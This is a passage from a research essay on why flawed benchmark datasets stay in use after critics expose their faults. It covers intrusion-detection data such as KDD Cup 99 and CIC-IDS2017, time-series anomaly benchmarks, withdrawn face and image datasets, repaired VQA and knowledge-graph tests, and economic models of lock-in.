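Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the review to CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They reported many more errors in how the attacks were run and in the features, documentation and labels of both datasets. They concluded that these errors undermined the findings of many publications. They also rebuilt the data and, unlike the original makers, published their labelling rules.

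### One published result, rerun

*Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, shows how such errors can affect a published method, CADE, which is meant to detect kinds of traffic it hasn't been trained on. Its designers trained it on harmless traffic and two attack classes from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then tested whether it detected a third. It did very well, but they had left the time of each flow in the data. The laboratory had run each attack within a short period, so the time alone could reveal an attack.

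Flood and Engelen reran the test with and without the time, on both the original data and a corrected version. These are the F1 scores:

| Unseen attack | Original, with time | Original, without time | Corrected, with time | Corrected, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

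On the corrected data, CADE detected two of the three attacks almost perfectly even without the time, so for those two the scores don't support Flood's claim that performance fell severely in every setup except the original one. But they do show that a reader couldn't tell from the published scores which attacks CADE could detect. CADE had probably been relying on the time to find infiltration, but could find it without the time once the labels were right. It failed completely to detect SSH password guessing.

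### Nearly right with one column

Classifiers can learn shortcuts even when a dataset's labels are correct. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, trained a classifier on a single column, the destination port, which is the port number a connection is addressed to. They balanced the test sets so that guessing would be right half the time. They reported that the port alone was enough to separate attacks from harmless traffic in ten datasets with 70% to 100% accuracy. Accuracy was 91.8% on CIC-IDS2017, 89.7% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 75.7% on the full UNSW-NB15. Their summary slightly overstates the results, because accuracy was 66% on one older dataset, ISCX-IDS2012, and 55% on one set of infiltration attacks from 2018.

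The port helped identify attacks because the simulated users visited only a few services, while some attacks, especially port scans, tried a great many. An unusual port therefore almost always meant an attack. The port helped much less where the attackers and the simulated users both went mainly to web servers.

A detector that used only the port would be useless on a real network. When D'hooge and colleagues ran theirs on the harmless CIC-IDS2017 flows left over from balancing, it wrongly flagged about 15% of them. But a detector given the port alongside 80 other columns can use the same shortcut, and its score won't show how much the port contributed. D'hooge and colleagues list more than two dozen articles that kept the port or similar information, though they searched specifically for such articles, so the list doesn't show how common the practice is. In one of the articles, which has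 169 citations, an automatic procedure had picked the port as one of the most useful features.

Some attacks do target particular services, which is a reason to keep the port, and Engelen and colleagues call its use debatable. D'hooge and colleagues want it left out altogether, because the port is uninformative if attacks and harmless traffic are equally common on every port, and becomes a shortcut if they aren't.

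In *Castles Built on Sand* (2023), D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues tested what remained after removing shortcuts of this kind. They used a very simple classifier, called one rule, which compares one feature with one threshold, for example by flagging every flow that lasts longer than ten seconds. They built one rule for each feature and averaged the answers of all the rules that did better than chance. They tested this method on 17 security datasets, 14 of network traffic and three of malicious software. They measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless example. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

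The averaged rules scored between 0.965 and 1.0 on all six attack classes tested in the version of CIC-IDS2017 that Engelen's group had corrected. D'hooge and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections improved the data but still call it trivial to classify. That is fair for botnets, where the rules caught every attack, but less so for denial of service, where they missed about 18%. On another recent dataset, USB-IDS-1, a single comparison scored 0.999. Researchers can't use data like this to show that a complicated neural network is worthwhile, because the simplest method already scores close to the maximum.

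The older datasets were harder for the averaged rules, which scored 0.93 on NSL-KDD and 0.78 on UNSW-NB15. Both have fixed test sets containing attacks that differ from those in the training data. In this respect, researchers who moved from NSL-KDD to CIC-IDS2017 moved to an easier test. But a low score isn't always a good sign. The rules did no better than chance on CTU-13 and CIDDS-001, because the few remaining features had nearly the same values for attacks and harmless traffic. D'hooge and colleagues doubt that any method could do well on these two datasets.

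### Faults in the design

Flood examined the raw packets of seven datasets, including UNSW-NB15 and the two Canadian ones, to find the causes of such easy scores. The work covered more than 65 attack classes, and part of it appeared as a conference paper in 2024. Flood grouped similar flows in each class, checked the packets behind examples from each group to see what had happened, and found six recurring kinds of fault.

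- **Poor diversity.** Every denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 hits the same web page. As a result, 97% of these flows have almost the same amount of data coming back from the server, an amount that never occurs in harmless traffic. A well-known detector called LUCID uses 100 values per flow and gets 99.7% accuracy on this data. With only three values, Flood's simple classifier did just as well.
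- **Features that give the attack away.** In UNSW-NB15, the protocol and the time-to-live value separate attacks from harmless traffic with 98% accuracy, apparently because attacks and harmless traffic went to machines with different operating systems. The time-to-live value had already given away attacks in Lincoln Laboratory's 1999 data, a flaw published 12 years before UNSW-NB15 appeared.
- **Unclear labels.** UNSW-NB15 has an attack class called "Generic", which its documentation describes as attacks on a type of encryption. It consists mostly of DNS traffic, the routine lookups that turn website names into addresses.
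- **Wrong labels.** In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, whole stages of the infiltration attack carry the label for harmless traffic.
- **Attacks that never happened.** In the same dataset, the attackers trying to guess file-transfer passwords contacted a closed port. Every attempt failed in the same way, so the flows are nearly identical.
- **Artificial variety.** More than 15% of the packets in CIC-IDS2017 are retransmissions, compared with at most about 3% in normal traffic. The resulting odd flows keep classifiers from reaching 100%, which makes an easy task look hard enough to need a complicated method.

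To see whether researchers had noticed, Flood reviewed 38 papers that used these datasets, all published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2023, though the thesis's introduction gives the number as more than 40. Thirty-six took the labels at least partly on trust. Only three showed signs that someone had examined the raw packets, and none mentioned that some of the attacks had failed. The papers said little about the data, so Flood had to infer most of this from their methods. Flood also concedes that it is hard to tell how many of their conclusions would change. Many of the papers appeared before anyone had published the errors in these datasets, so the data they used had not yet been discredited.

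### Less varied than handwritten digits

Flood also compared the datasets with MNIST's handwritten digits, which machine-learning researchers regard as very simple. A neural network first compressed each example into 16 numbers. Flood then measured how well each of these numbers could be predicted from each of the others. The final score is calculated from a graph of these relationships, but it amounts to a simple average over all pairs of numbers:

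complexity = average of (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in one number that the other predicts. If the examples are all alike or follow one simple pattern, the score is close to 0.

MNIST's digits scored between 0.23 and 0.59. None of the attack classes tested in CIC-IDS2017 scored above 0.05, and none in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 scored above 0.07. Real traffic from an internet link between the United States and Japan also scored lower than most digits, mostly between 0.1 and 0.26, so the laboratories don't account for the whole gap. The real traffic is the fairer comparison, and the simulated attacks scored well below it too.

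The laboratories could clearly have made their denial-of-service floods less uniform, even if such attacks are repetitive by nature. To test this, Flood generated new attacks with 125 combinations of page size and connection speed, and these scored 0.14. A simple classifier that had a perfect F1 score on the CIC-IDS2017 flood managed only 0.68 on the new attacks mixed into the real traffic. The background traffic had also changed, so the variety of the attacks may not account for the whole drop.

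### What researchers use now

How much researchers still use KDD Cup 99 depends on the venue. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) counted the datasets used in 45 intrusion detection papers published at leading security conferences from 2020 to 2023. One paper used KDD Cup 99 (2%) and three used NSL-KDD (7%). CIC-IDS2017 was the most popular public dataset, used in 29% of the papers, but more papers used data that the researchers had collected themselves and mostly didn't share.

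The wider literature has been slower to change. *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion* (2024) cites a survey of 39 studies from 2017 to 2020, of which 66% used KDD Cup 99 or NSL-KDD, and 46% used KDD Cup 99. The gap may reflect the studies' earlier dates as well as less demanding reviewers, and Goldschmidt and Chudá think both matter. But *Temporal Analysis Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025) still lists NSL-KDD, CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15 as the three most common datasets in the research it reviewed, although more than 80 are available. *Few-Shot Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which covers the narrower field of detectors that learn from only a few examples, found 11 uses of CIC-IDS2017, six of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and only one of NSL-KDD.

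The corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017 have not replaced the original. Goldschmidt and Chudá found that most of the papers using the dataset relied on the uncorrected original, and they suspect the researchers didn't know about the errors or the fixes. Some of those papers came out before the first correction in 2021, so the count overstates how many ignored it. In Flood's sample, one paper used a corrected CIC-IDS2017 and another used a corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

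Researchers who want a corrected version have to choose among several. Engelen's group and Liu's group each released one, and D'hooge and colleagues keep other cleaned copies on Kaggle, a website for sharing data. These versions differ in their flows, features or labels, so two papers that both report results on "CIC-IDS2017" may have used different data. Flood warns that this makes methods hard to compare directly, and adds that new features can't fix the underlying design. For example, the flooding attack still targets a single web page in every version.

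## Discredited datasets in other fields, and datasets that were abandoned

Intrusion detection may be an unusually bad case, because real network traffic is private, staging attacks is hard, and many of KDD Cup 99's users were data-mining researchers, not security specialists. Researchers who look for anomalies in sensor data have also kept using tests for years after their flaws were published, but researchers in two other fields mostly moved to repaired tests soon after critics explained the flaws.

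### Four flaws in time-series benchmarks

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as the pressure in a pipe recorded every second. An anomaly detector looks for unusual stretches in the series, and researchers score it by comparing its alarms with labels in the data. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the most popular test data, from Yahoo, NASA, Numenta and a laboratory that had recorded server load. They reported that most of the individual series had at least one of four flaws: the anomalies were trivial to detect, the labels were wrong, there were too many anomalies, or the anomalies clustered at the end.

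They called a series trivial if one line of basic code could find its anomalies. For the Yahoo data, they used a rule that flags a measurement when it jumps too far from the one before:

|xₜ − xₜ₋₁| > u × m + c × s + b

Here xₜ is the current measurement, m and s are the average and standard deviation of nearby jumps, and u, c and b are constants. This rule or a close variant solved 316 of the 367 series (86%), including 66% of the 67 series from real systems and 91% of the other 300.

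These figures are a little less damning than they look, because Wu and Keogh used the labels to find the best constants for each series, and a detector working on new data wouldn't have those labels. But the result shows that a simple threshold can separate most of the anomalies from the rest of the data, so a high score on this dataset is not evidence that the task needs a neural network.

Numenta's New York taxi series, which dozens of papers had used to compare anomaly detectors, is poorly labelled. It records demand for taxis from July 2014 to January 2015, and its labels mark five anomalies: the city's marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh plotted the series and found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over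 the death of Eric Garner. The marathon label was also misleading, because the odd reading that day was caused by the clocks changing. A detector that found only the seven unlabelled events would score zero, even though all seven were real.

Anomalies are supposed to be rare, but in some of the NASA series a single anomaly fills more than half of the test data. In many of the Yahoo series the last anomaly comes close to the end, which Wu and Keogh call run-to-failure bias. This is probably because recordings of real machines often stop when the machine fails. A program that always flags the final measurement would have a good chance of being right. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024), in *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series*, are less sure that the pattern is a flaw, since machines do tend to run normally and then fail.

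Correia and colleagues extended the rest of the criticism to datasets that Wu and Keogh hadn't examined. One is SWaT, which records 51 sensors and actuators in a small water treatment plant while researchers attack it. A single attack accounts for about 65% of the anomalous time steps, and a threshold on one sensor is enough to detect it. That threshold alone gives an F1 score of 0.76.

A common scoring rule called "point adjustment" makes long anomalies like this one even easier to detect, because one alarm anywhere in an anomalous stretch counts as detecting the whole stretch. Suppose a program ignores the data and raises an alarm at random at one time step in a thousand. SWaT's longest attack lasts about 34,900 time steps, so the program is almost certain to raise an alarm during it and get credit for every step. It will also raise about 395 false alarms over the roughly 395,000 normal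 time steps. After adjustment, about 99% of its alarms are correct and it is credited with detecting at least 64% of the anomalous steps, which gives an F1 score of about 0.78. Correia and colleagues cite an experiment in which random alarms beat most of the leading models under this rule.

Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon all four sources and to discount papers that relied on them. They also released a replacement, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, in which each test series has exactly one anomaly. They confirmed some anomalies with a second recording, such as using a patient's electrocardiogram to locate an irregular heartbeat in a blood-flow signal. In other series they inserted a plausible anomaly, such as a single left footstep in a recording of someone's right foot. They had asked hundreds of research groups for data and received none.

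### Six years later

The archive was easy to pass over because each of its series contains only one variable, while a factory or a spacecraft has many sensors. Correia and colleagues declined to recommend it for that reason, and *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) lists the same drawback. *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024) introduced TSB-AD, a collection of 1,070 series selected from 40 existing datasets. It includes both single-variable and multivariable series, and its users avoid point adjustment.

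Several papers from 2026 have adopted it, including *No Scale Left Behind*, *PaAno+* and Park and Kang's *PaAno*. Park and Kang note that large neural networks have shown no significant advantage over simpler methods under stricter tests, as Wu and Keogh suspected when they wrote of an illusion of progress.

Other researchers kept using these datasets. In February 2026 *COMET* (2026) tested its method on SWaT and a related water dataset, the two NASA datasets, and PSM, which contains data from eBay's servers. In May *POST* (2026) called a similar group of five "authoritative testbeds". *FirstDiff* (2026) used a similar selection in August, as did *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) in October. *Signature-Kernel One-Class Learning with Manifold Regularisation for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) cites Wu and Keogh's critique as a reference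 for one of the NASA datasets, although Wu and Keogh had told people to stop using that dataset.

These papers are examples, so they can't show what share of the field has moved away from the old datasets. They do suggest that it has moved least in work on data from many sensors. The papers that kept using the old datasets tested on this kind of data, which the UCR archive didn't include. But the lack of a replacement can't be the whole explanation, because TSB-AD had been available for more than a year when the 2026 papers appeared.

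Researchers who move to a new collection sometimes keep using the old data. *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the Yahoo and Numenta series in TSB-AD still have their original flaws, and excludes them. Jensen, Yang and colleagues (2025) released TAB, another large collection meant to fix the field's evaluations, and *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (2026) used it as the source for its copy of SWaT. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) tested on TSB-AD and then on the UCR archive without TSB-AD's corrections, to keep its results comparable with earlier studies. Park and Kang now criticize the UCR archive itself because they consider it unrealistic to assume that an anomaly occurs only once in a series.

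### Image datasets that outlived their withdrawal

The makers of several image datasets withdrew them altogether. DukeMTMC was video that researchers recorded in 2014 with eight cameras on the Duke University campus, without the consent of the people in it. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, gathered from the web without asking them, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. Both were taken down in April or June 2019, depending on the account. Tiny Images sorted very small pictures under more than 50,000 nouns, some of them racist or misogynistic slurs. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that the paper describing Tiny Images had more than 1,700 citations, and that the dataset's makers withdrew it because they had no way to find every offensive picture.

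These datasets had ethical faults rather than misleading scores, so they stayed in use for a different reason than KDD Cup 99 did. But they show that a dataset can stay in use even after its maker withdraws it, which is the strongest step a maker can take.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, 2021) examined about a fifth of the papers that cited DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or their known derivatives. In that sample, papers published in 2020, after the withdrawals, used DukeMTMC or a derivative 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative 54 times. If the sample is representative, the totals for that year were roughly 365 and 270. Peng and colleagues regard their counts as minimums because they kept finding derivatives that weren't on their list. But some of the 2020 papers must have been under way before the data disappeared, so not all of them reflect a decision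 to use withdrawn data.

Most of this use went through derivatives. An earlier post by the same group, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the withdrawal, at least 116 of them through a derivative dataset. The most popular was DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of cropped pictures for testing whether a program can recognise the same pedestrian on different cameras. Its makers had copied the images they needed, so it stayed online after the original video was taken down. According to *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020), a group at Imperial College London offered its own cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M as training data for a competition at a major computer vision conference in 2019. Peng and colleagues also found 20 online repositories that still offered models trained on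 MS-Celeb-1M.

The makers also gave users little reason to stop using the data. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over", and left only filler text on the dataset's website. One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research rules, but not through any official channel for the dataset. Its page just stopped loading. Someone who downloaded a derivative dataset could easily have missed that anything was wrong.

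Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that used it in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. But the two groups searched in different ways, so the drop may not be real. Peng and colleagues did not count uses of Tiny Images. Two of the best-known image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, are labelled subsets of Tiny Images and stayed in wide use after it was withdrawn.

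### Two tests that gave way to repaired versions

The first large dataset for visual question answering, VQA, appeared in 2015. A program receives a picture and must answer a question about it. In 2017 Goyal and colleagues showed that a program could often answer correctly without the picture. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" to 87% of those that began "Do you see a". They released a second version that pairs a question with two similar pictures that have different answers, so a program that guesses from the wording alone gets at least one of them wrong.

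*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) charts the record scores on one part of the original VQA. Five models set records between October 2015 and April 2017, and none did in the rest of the data, which run to the middle of 2021. The records stopped at about the time the second version came out, which is consistent with researchers moving to it quickly. But records are only a rough sign of use, since a paper can test on a dataset without setting a record.

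The other case comes from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as "a wheel is part of a car". A program sees some of the links and has to predict the missing ones. In two standard tests from 2013, FB15k and WN18, many links in the test set also appeared in the training set in reverse. For example, a program might have to predict what a wheel is part of when its training data already stated that a car has a wheel. Toutanova and Chen removed the redundant links from FB15k in 2015. In 2018 Dettmers and colleagues did the same for WN18, and showed that a simple program that only reversed known links matched the best models on both original tests. For a few years, papers often reported results on both the original and repaired versions, and later papers mostly used only the repaired ones. It is hard to tell how complete the move was without a count like the one Özgür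 and Erdem made for KDD Cup 99.

Switching took little work in both fields because the repaired tests kept the same task and much the same format, so researchers could run their existing programs on them. Researchers also reported results on both versions for a while, which kept new results comparable with old ones. Several of VQA's original makers helped repair it, and the yearly competition on the dataset moved to the new version in 2017, so anyone who wanted to enter had to use that version.

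A corrected dataset that is easy to adopt isn't enough to make researchers switch, however. NSL-KDD was also a cleaned version in a familiar format, yet most of the journal articles that Özgür and Erdem reviewed still used the original KDD Cup 99. Where researchers publish may explain the difference. Work on visual question answering and knowledge graphs appears largely at a small number of conferences, where a few reviewers who know about a flaw can influence most of the field. The KDD Cup articles were spread over 65 journals. Within intrusion detection, papers at the leading security conferences had almost stopped using KDD Cup 99 by the early 2020s, which fits this explanation. But two successful replacements are too few to confirm it, and whether researchers can coordinate a switch may matter as much as where they publish.

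### How common long survival is

People mostly remember the discredited datasets that survived. Özgür and Erdem counted articles that used KDD Cup 99 because researchers were still writing them, and nobody would have done this for a dataset that had gone out of use in 2002. If critics found fatal flaws in 100 datasets and researchers dropped 90 of them within two years, the remaining ten would be the subject of nearly all the complaints and reviews a decade later. A reader of those reviews would think that discredited datasets almost always survive, when only 10% did. Because of this selection effect, the well-documented cases prove that discredited datasets can survive for a long time but are little evidence of how often they do.

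Estimating how often this happens would require data on all benchmarks, including the forgotten ones. Ott and colleagues come closest, with an analysis of 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. They used results from Papers With Code, a website that collected scores from published papers. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more different dates, so nearly half had very little recorded use after their first result.

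The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, and the top 5% of computer vision datasets appeared in as many as the other 95%. When Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 little-used ones, 35% of the popular group and none of the unpopular group had their own leaderboard. Half of the popular datasets came from a top company or university, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Ott and colleagues didn't compare the datasets' validity, so their results can't show whether validity helps a benchmark last.

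Ott and colleagues call a benchmark disbanded once it has no further results. Among benchmarks that had caught on, very few were disbanded before 2020, but most dated from 2015 to 2019, so they had hardly had time to be abandoned. More were disbanded from 2020 on, with the most in 2021, though some of those may only look abandoned because the data end soon afterwards. The study gives no distribution of lifetimes, so we can't tell from it what share of benchmarks last ten years or more.

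A gap in the data that matters more here is that Papers With Code held only about a third of the record-setting results that Ott and colleagues estimated to exist. Articles in minor journals that set no records are even easier to miss, and they made up much of the late use of KDD Cup 99. The study also doesn't separate benchmarks with a published flaw from the rest, so a benchmark that drops out of the data may have been discredited, saturated or just unfashionable.

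Selection also affects which datasets get criticised. Few people would spend months auditing a test that nobody uses, so published flaws are probably concentrated in popular datasets. These have more users to persuade and more earlier results to compare with, so the famous cases are a poor guide to the fate of an obscure benchmark and a better one for a widely used test. Even so, researchers moved on from the original VQA, FB15k and WN18, which were also popular.

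## Why researchers keep using a dataset they know is flawed

Researchers soon moved on from the original VQA but kept using KDD Cup 99, although critics had clearly explained the flaws in both. How long a dataset stays in use must therefore depend on more than how bad its flaws are. There are five common explanations for long use. Several can be true of the same dataset, but each leads us to expect something different.

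| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of the flaw | Papers don't mention the flaw, and people who learn of it stop using the dataset |
| Lack of an alternative | Use falls once a better dataset is available |
| Comparability | Researchers run the test in the same way as earlier papers did, and switch when others switch |
| Publication incentives | Researchers favour data that gives high scores, and few spend time checking or repairing data |
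| Reviewing norms | Use differs between venues whose reviewers expect different things, even if everyone could read the same critiques |

### Did the users know?

The best evidence that researchers are unaware of flaws comes from computer security. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes, such as testing on unrepresentative data. Every paper had at least three. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances of these mistakes, which Arp and colleagues took as a sign that researchers weren't aware of them. They also surveyed 135 of the papers' authors, and most of the 49 who replied agreed that awareness was lacking.

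If a paper doesn't mention a problem, though, that is only weak evidence that its authors didn't know about it. Arp and colleagues concede that some authors may have left the problems out on purpose. In the survey, 69% of respondents agreed that unrepresentative data is common in security papers, but it wasn't among the mistakes respondents considered easy to avoid. This suggests that some researchers know about the problem and don't have a good remedy. However, nearly all respondents had read the critique before answering, so the survey can't show what they knew when they wrote their papers.

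Ignorance is unlikely to be the main reason researchers kept using KDD Cup 99 in later years. Divekar, Parekh and colleagues wrote in *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018) that researchers frequently used the data even though several studies had questioned it. Özgür and Erdem knew about Brugger's letter and still gave advice to people who wanted to keep using the data. A researcher can now find the wider criticism summarized in one paragraph of *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026), which cites critiques from 2010 to 2023 of intrusion data and of how researchers test on it.

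Many users may not have known about all the flaws. Someone who read only the abstract of the paper that introduced NSL-KDD would have learned that the new version was free of the shortcomings mentioned there, and could reasonably have thought the problem was solved. Ignorance, which Goldschmidt and Chudá suspected, is also more plausible for CIC-IDS2017, because nobody published its labelling errors until 2021.

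### Privacy, convenience and the lack of anything better

For the first few years, researchers had a good excuse. Brugger says they kept using the DARPA traffic and KDD Cup 99 after McHugh's 2000 critique "for lack of anything better", and Tavallaee and colleagues still defended NSL-KDD on the same grounds in 2009.

Privacy is a large part of the difficulty. A test needs labels, but nobody knows the purpose of every connection on a real network, and outsiders can't check the labels without seeing traffic that may contain private messages. According to *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), MAWIFlow, a dataset of real traffic, changes over time as real networks do but lacks complete labels because of privacy constraints. CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are fully labelled, but some of the labels are wrong, and the attacks are unrealistically separated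 in time from the harmless traffic. Researchers therefore have to choose between real traffic with incomplete labels and artificial traffic with unreliable ones. Arp and colleagues also say that researchers have often generated synthetic data because real attacks are difficult to collect.

A lack of alternatives can't be the whole explanation for the continued use of KDD Cup 99. The number of journal articles using it doubled in 2015, when the ISCX and Kyoto datasets had been available for years. Stronger evidence is that most of those articles used the original dataset, which contains duplicates, although NSL-KDD, a cleaned version in the same format, was available.

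Convenience can't explain that choice either, because the two tables were equally easy to load. It does help explain why both were more popular than raw recordings. A researcher who starts from packets has to write a program that turns them into rows, or trust someone else's, and Engelen and colleagues showed how badly such a program can go wrong. With a ready-made table, a researcher can test a new classifier the same afternoon.

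The excuse became somewhat more convincing again in the 2020s, because the newer datasets also turned out to have serious faults. A researcher who had read the critiques would know that simple rules do better on CIC-IDS2017 than on NSL-KDD, and might see little reason to switch to the newer one.

### What lock-in means

A researcher who switches to a better dataset may be worse off, because earlier papers report no results on it to compare against. If every researcher is in this position, the field can stay with the worse dataset even though everyone would gain from switching together, a situation economists call lock-in.

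In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist Arthur (1983) describes an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more useful as more drivers choose it, so if one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone ends up there, whether or not it is the better side. A small reward for driving on the other side would then change nobody's choice. Arthur calls an outcome flexible if an arbitrarily small change in an option's value would change how many people choose it at some later stage. A locked-in outcome is inflexible in this sense.

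Arthur published a later version in 1989, and *Path dependence*, by the economic historian Puffert, reproduces its numbers. Half of the people prefer technology A. At the start, A is worth 10 to them and B is worth 8. For the other half, these values are reversed. Each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everyone. Once A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, it is worth more than B even to people who preferred B, and from then on everyone chooses it. Which technology gets that lead depends on who happens to choose first.

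The outcome can also be worse for everyone. In Arthur's second set of numbers, A starts at 10 and gains 0.1 per adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person takes A because it is worth more, which makes A more attractive to the next person, and nobody ever tries B. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if people had adopted it instead.

Benchmarks can also become standard by accident. Eriksson and colleagues mention the Lena image, a standard test picture in computer vision that came from a 1972 issue of *Playboy*. According to the most credible account, someone happened to walk in with the magazine when researchers needed a picture.

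David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, applied this kind of reasoning to the typewriter keyboard and named three conditions that produce lock-in. They carry over to datasets fairly well:

- Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system have to fit together. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and a dataset is worth more to a researcher if there are published scores and working code for it.
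- Economies of scale mean that a system becomes cheaper or more useful for each user as more people adopt it. Each new paper that tests on a dataset gives later researchers one more result to compare with.
- Investments are nearly irreversible if people can't transfer them to another system. Typists couldn't cheaply relearn their skill. Researchers can't convert a score on one dataset into a score on another, so they have to run the old methods again.

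Irreversibility is weaker for datasets than for typing. Downloading another table takes minutes, and a researcher can use two datasets in the same paper.

### Lock-in, habit and good reasons

David rejects the idea that people kept the QWERTY layout merely out of habit. Each typist and each office made a sensible choice given what everyone else was doing. By contrast, someone who uses a dataset out of habit hasn't weighed the choice. They may use it because a supervisor did or because it came with the code.

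Other researchers have good reasons to use a flawed dataset. Twenty-three of the KDD Cup 99 articles used the data as a large table for testing general methods, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether the traffic looks real.

We can tell these cases apart by asking what users would do if everyone else moved to a better dataset. People who are locked in would follow. People acting out of habit would carry on, at least for a while, and so would those whose conclusions the flaw doesn't affect. We can rarely tell from a single paper which kind of user wrote it, but we can tell from what the rest of a field does after some researchers switch datasets.

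Lock-in and habit are sometimes hard to tell apart. In a later essay, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David suggests that economists themselves resisted historical methods because they had already invested in another way of thinking. A researcher who has spent years learning the peculiarities of one dataset could resist switching for the same reason.

### A small model of switching

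The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a dataset is worth its validity plus c times the share of the field that uses it. Let v be the validity of the old dataset, let the new one be better by 4, and let c be 10. If s is the share of researchers using the old dataset, then

value of the old dataset = v + 10s

value of the new dataset = v + 4 + 10(1 − s)

The new dataset is worth more if 14 is greater than 20s, which means that s must be below 0.7.

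| Share using the old dataset | Value of the old dataset | Value of the new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | v + 10 | v + 4 |
| 80% | v + 8 | v + 6 |
| 70% | v + 7 | v + 7 |
| 50% | v + 5 | v + 9 |
| 0% | v | v + 14 |

While more than 70% of the field uses the old dataset, nobody gains by switching alone. The first person to leave loses 6, although everyone would be 4 better off if the whole field moved. In general, the threshold is

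s = 1/2 + d/(2c)

where d is the new dataset's advantage in validity. Raising d from 4 to 5 moves the threshold from 70% to 75%, which makes no difference to a field where everyone uses the old dataset. This is the inflexibility that Arthur described. If d is greater than c, there is no lock-in, because the new dataset is worth more even to its first user.

An individual can't make the new dataset the better choice for everyone else, but a group can if slightly more than 30% of the field moves together. Until the others follow, the group's members are worse off, getting about v + 7 instead of v + 10, so they need some confidence that the others will move too.

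Puffert describes an objection to the theory by the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, who argue that people who can see a better outcome usually find a way to reach it. For example, the owner of a better product can sell it below cost to the first customers and recover the money later. Arthur's model excludes this because it assumes that nobody owns or promotes the technologies. That assumption suits most research datasets, which are free, so their makers can't attract users by cutting the price or fund the effort from later profits. But someone else can coordinate the move, as the organisers of the VQA competition did when they switched it to the repaired version of the dataset in 2017.

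Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that QWERTY had locked typists in to a much worse keyboard. They found that the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Similarly, a field that ignores a new dataset may be locked in to the old one, or the new one may not be much better.

### Reporting results on both datasets

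Researchers don't have to choose only one dataset. Suppose that a paper reporting results on both gets the better dataset's validity and can be compared with every other paper, at the price of extra work worth k. Its value is then

v + 4 + 10 − k = v + 14 − k

If k is 2, this comes to v + 12, which is more than the v + 10 from using only the old dataset. This is true even for the first person who does it, so the field can start to change without coordination. If k is more than 4, nobody has a reason to start.

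Later, researchers can drop the old dataset. A paper that uses only the new dataset is worth v + 4, plus 10 times the share of papers that report results on the new dataset, whether alone or alongside the old one. When k is 2, a paper is worth more without the old dataset once that share passes 80%. Papers on knowledge graphs followed roughly this pattern when the field moved to its repaired tests.

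A researcher who reports results on both the old and new datasets has to run the earlier methods on the new one if nobody else has, or the new results have nothing to be compared with. Reporting both also keeps the discredited scores in circulation, and readers may quote the more flattering number.

In this model, when testing on both datasets takes little effort, researchers readily start doing it but are slow to stop, because dropping the old dataset saves them little. If k is only 0.5, they gain by dropping it only once 95% of papers report results on the new one. This may partly explain why old datasets stay in use in fields where a program can run a whole collection of them automatically.

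### How concentrated the use of datasets is

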